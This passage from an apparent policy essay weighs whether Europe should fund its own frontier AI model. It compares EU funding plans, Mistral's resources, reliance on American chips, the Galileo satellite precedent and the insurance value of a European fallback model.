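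The other large plans cover much more than frontier models. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries want to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI through a joint project called IPCEI-AI. The EU also plans a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies working on AI, quantum computing and other technologies. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum looks like all promise* (Gupta, 2026) finds that the EU meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private investors. By that rule, the gigafactories have better prospects than the equity fund, which depends on private investment that the EU cannot compel.

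#### How far the money goes

A three-year, €800 billion programme would spend about €730 million a day. The table shows how long each European plan's funding would last at that rate.

| Plan | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Days of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI, private commitments | €0.8 billion | Launched, laboratory due to open in 2027 | 1 |
| IPCEI-AI | Over €10 billion | Launched by 19 countries | 14 |
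| Seven gigafactories | €28–35 billion or more, much of it private | Bids invited in July | 38–48 |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Planned, dependent on private investors | 68 |

The four plans' combined funding would last a little over four months. That is an overestimate, because the plans may count some of the same private money twice, and most of the money is for other purposes.

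Mistral has the best claim to the money of any European company. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Treating a euro as a dollar, that would pay for fewer than three of the $600 million training runs, even if Mistral spent none of it on salaries. Earlier that year Mistral had announced a site near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips in its first phase, less than a fifth as many as a gigafactory would have.

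Sales will not make up the difference soon. Nič reports that all European model developers together earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The two American companies' combined annual revenue has grown from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years, so the European developers together earn less than $2 billion a year. Europe also attracted only 5 to 6% of the world's private investment in AI last year.

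Larger European companies are showing more interest. In December, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other groups promised to work together on AI projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). That figure is a forecast of the projects' eventual value, not funding available to buy chips. President Macron said at the summit that Europeans were convinced they could win the AI race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

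Two days earlier, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported an EU envoy's estimate of the time left. EFAI's laboratory will open four to seven months into that period, and large data centres take years to build. Europe can train useful models, as Mistral already does, but present plans include no means of staying at the frontier, so the third premise fails under those plans.

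### American chips

Even with unlimited money, a European developer would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia or another American company. Europe would then depend on American companies for chips instead of models. Most of the national projects in the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026, also kept a foreign partner, usually an American one.

An agency that only runs a model can keep using its old accelerators for years. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier needs a new and larger set almost every year, so an American order to stop sales would hurt it much sooner. Training its own frontier models would make Europe less dependent on American models but more dependent on American hardware, at least until someone in Europe can make competitive chips.

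Washington also tightened its rules further in November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on foreigners' remote access to advanced chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Euronews' *US clamps down on chip 'loophole' in foreign access* (2026). The rule seems to be aimed at users in China, Russia and Iran who rent chips in other countries. European data centres may have to check more carefully who their customers are, although European developers are not the target. The rule also shows that American officials want a say in how people use the chips after delivery.

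Europe could respond to a chip embargo by withholding ASML's machines, which makes an embargo less likely than another order about models. That threat would be more believable than it was over a suspended chatbot, because both sides would suffer similar damage.

### The Galileo precedent

Supporters of a European model can point to Galileo. Europe already had free access to GPS, and in December 2001 the Pentagon urged NATO allies to reconsider their plan for a rival system, but European governments went ahead. Today ordinary phones combine signals from both systems, which gives a more accurate position than GPS alone.

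Galileo's planners first expected private companies to pay for much of the system, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007 and the EU paid for it with public money. The gigafactories and the equity fund also rely on private investors, so they could face the same problem. Galileo supplements GPS, and a European model could similarly work alongside Claude or ChatGPT and take over if they became unavailable.

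The comparison with Galileo fails on time and cost. A Galileo satellite is designed to last about twelve years, and it still provides usable position fixes when it is old. A model loses its advantage within months, once open-weight models catch up. The standard Galileo's engineers had to meet hardly changed while they worked, so a delay of several years was embarrassing but did not make the system useless. A frontier model that arrived several years late would be almost useless for finding new flaws.

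Galileo cost roughly €10 billion over two decades. The strategy's estimate for frontier AI is eighty times as much in three years.

Galileo was not fully independent either. SpaceX launched Galileo satellites from Florida in 2024 because European rockets were late and Russian ones were no longer available. British companies helped build the system, but Britain lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the EU. Britain considered building its own satellites but gave up the plan in 2020. All seven of EFAI's founding countries are in the EU, so British agencies could end up asking Brussels for access to a European model, much as ENISA asked Anthropic.

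### Whether dependence costs more

The fourth premise compares the cost of building with the harm that dependence might do. An €800 billion programme costs about €267 billion a year, more than the EU's entire annual budget. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that Europe loses access to American models for a long time. One such loss would have to do about €2.7 trillion of damage, or some 15% of the EU's yearly economic output, to justify the spending as insurance alone.

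Nothing in the record of cyber defence comes close to that. Even in a shutdown much longer than June's, agencies could do most of their routine work with open-weight models, though they would be several months behind in the search for new flaws. That delay could be dangerous for a ministry or a power grid, but spending some of the money for a European model on faster repairs would protect them better.

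If a European lab reached the frontier, income from customers would bring the programme's net cost well below €267 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, which gives an idea of how large that income might be. But by the strategy's figures, customers spend about a hundred times as much on American frontier models as on Europe's "fast follower", so a programme that ended slightly behind the frontier would recover hardly any of its costs. This helps explain why a half-hearted attempt is, according to the strategy, probably the worst option.

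The case for building a European model also depends on how much AI will matter outside cyber defence. The strategy is written for a future in which AI transforms the economy, science and world politics before 2030. In that future, Europe could lose much of its prosperity along with its access, and a figure of €2.7 trillion would not be absurd. The strategy's contributors call this assumption contestable. Anyone who accepts it has a serious economic argument for building, but the needs of ENISA and the BSI add very little to it.

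### Shared and smaller projects

A coalition of middle powers could share the cost of training a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries pool their capabilities by region, although they consider it unrealistic for dependent states to train models at the leaders' pace. By their figures, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, with China holding about 15%. Even a coalition of every other country would therefore have less than China.

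China's example is also encouraging, because Moonshot and Z.ai have each come within months of the American leaders using only part of the Chinese total. American officials say that Moonshot got there partly by copying an American model and using banned chips. A coalition that respected the law would probably find it harder to catch up. It would also have to agree on where to keep the weights and who could use the model first. A member that later left could lose access, as Britain did with Galileo's government service after leaving the EU.

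Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should aim for the best use of AI across its economy and society instead of competing to build frontier models. He thinks this requires useful models more than the most powerful ones. This is good advice for under-resourced defenders such as small hospitals.

His argument is weaker on the risk of losing access. He claims that no superpower could use AI for military, political or economic domination without bringing down the whole world order, including itself. But the US can cut Europeans off without seeking domination, as the Commerce Department did in June when it acted hastily over a security worry. Deeper adoption would have made that interruption more painful.

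Europe could also aim to follow the frontier closely by supporting a developer, perhaps Mistral, to release an open-weight model every year that stayed within about six months of it. Such a model would give defenders no head start and would probably make little money. But it would keep an up-to-date fallback available if Chinese and American companies stopped publishing weights, and government agencies could add their own security training.

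The strategy's warning about half-hearted attempts applies less here, because the project would be insurance and would not have to beat competitors in the market. But its costs would still rise every year. If one training run costs $600 million now and a follower can do the same work for a quarter of that, the follower's first model would cost $150 million. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski give, its fourth would cost between $1.2 billion and $6.4 billion. European governments could afford the lower figure without much difficulty. At the higher figure, they would have to decide each year how much their own fallback was worth while Moonshot and Amazon still offered one for free.
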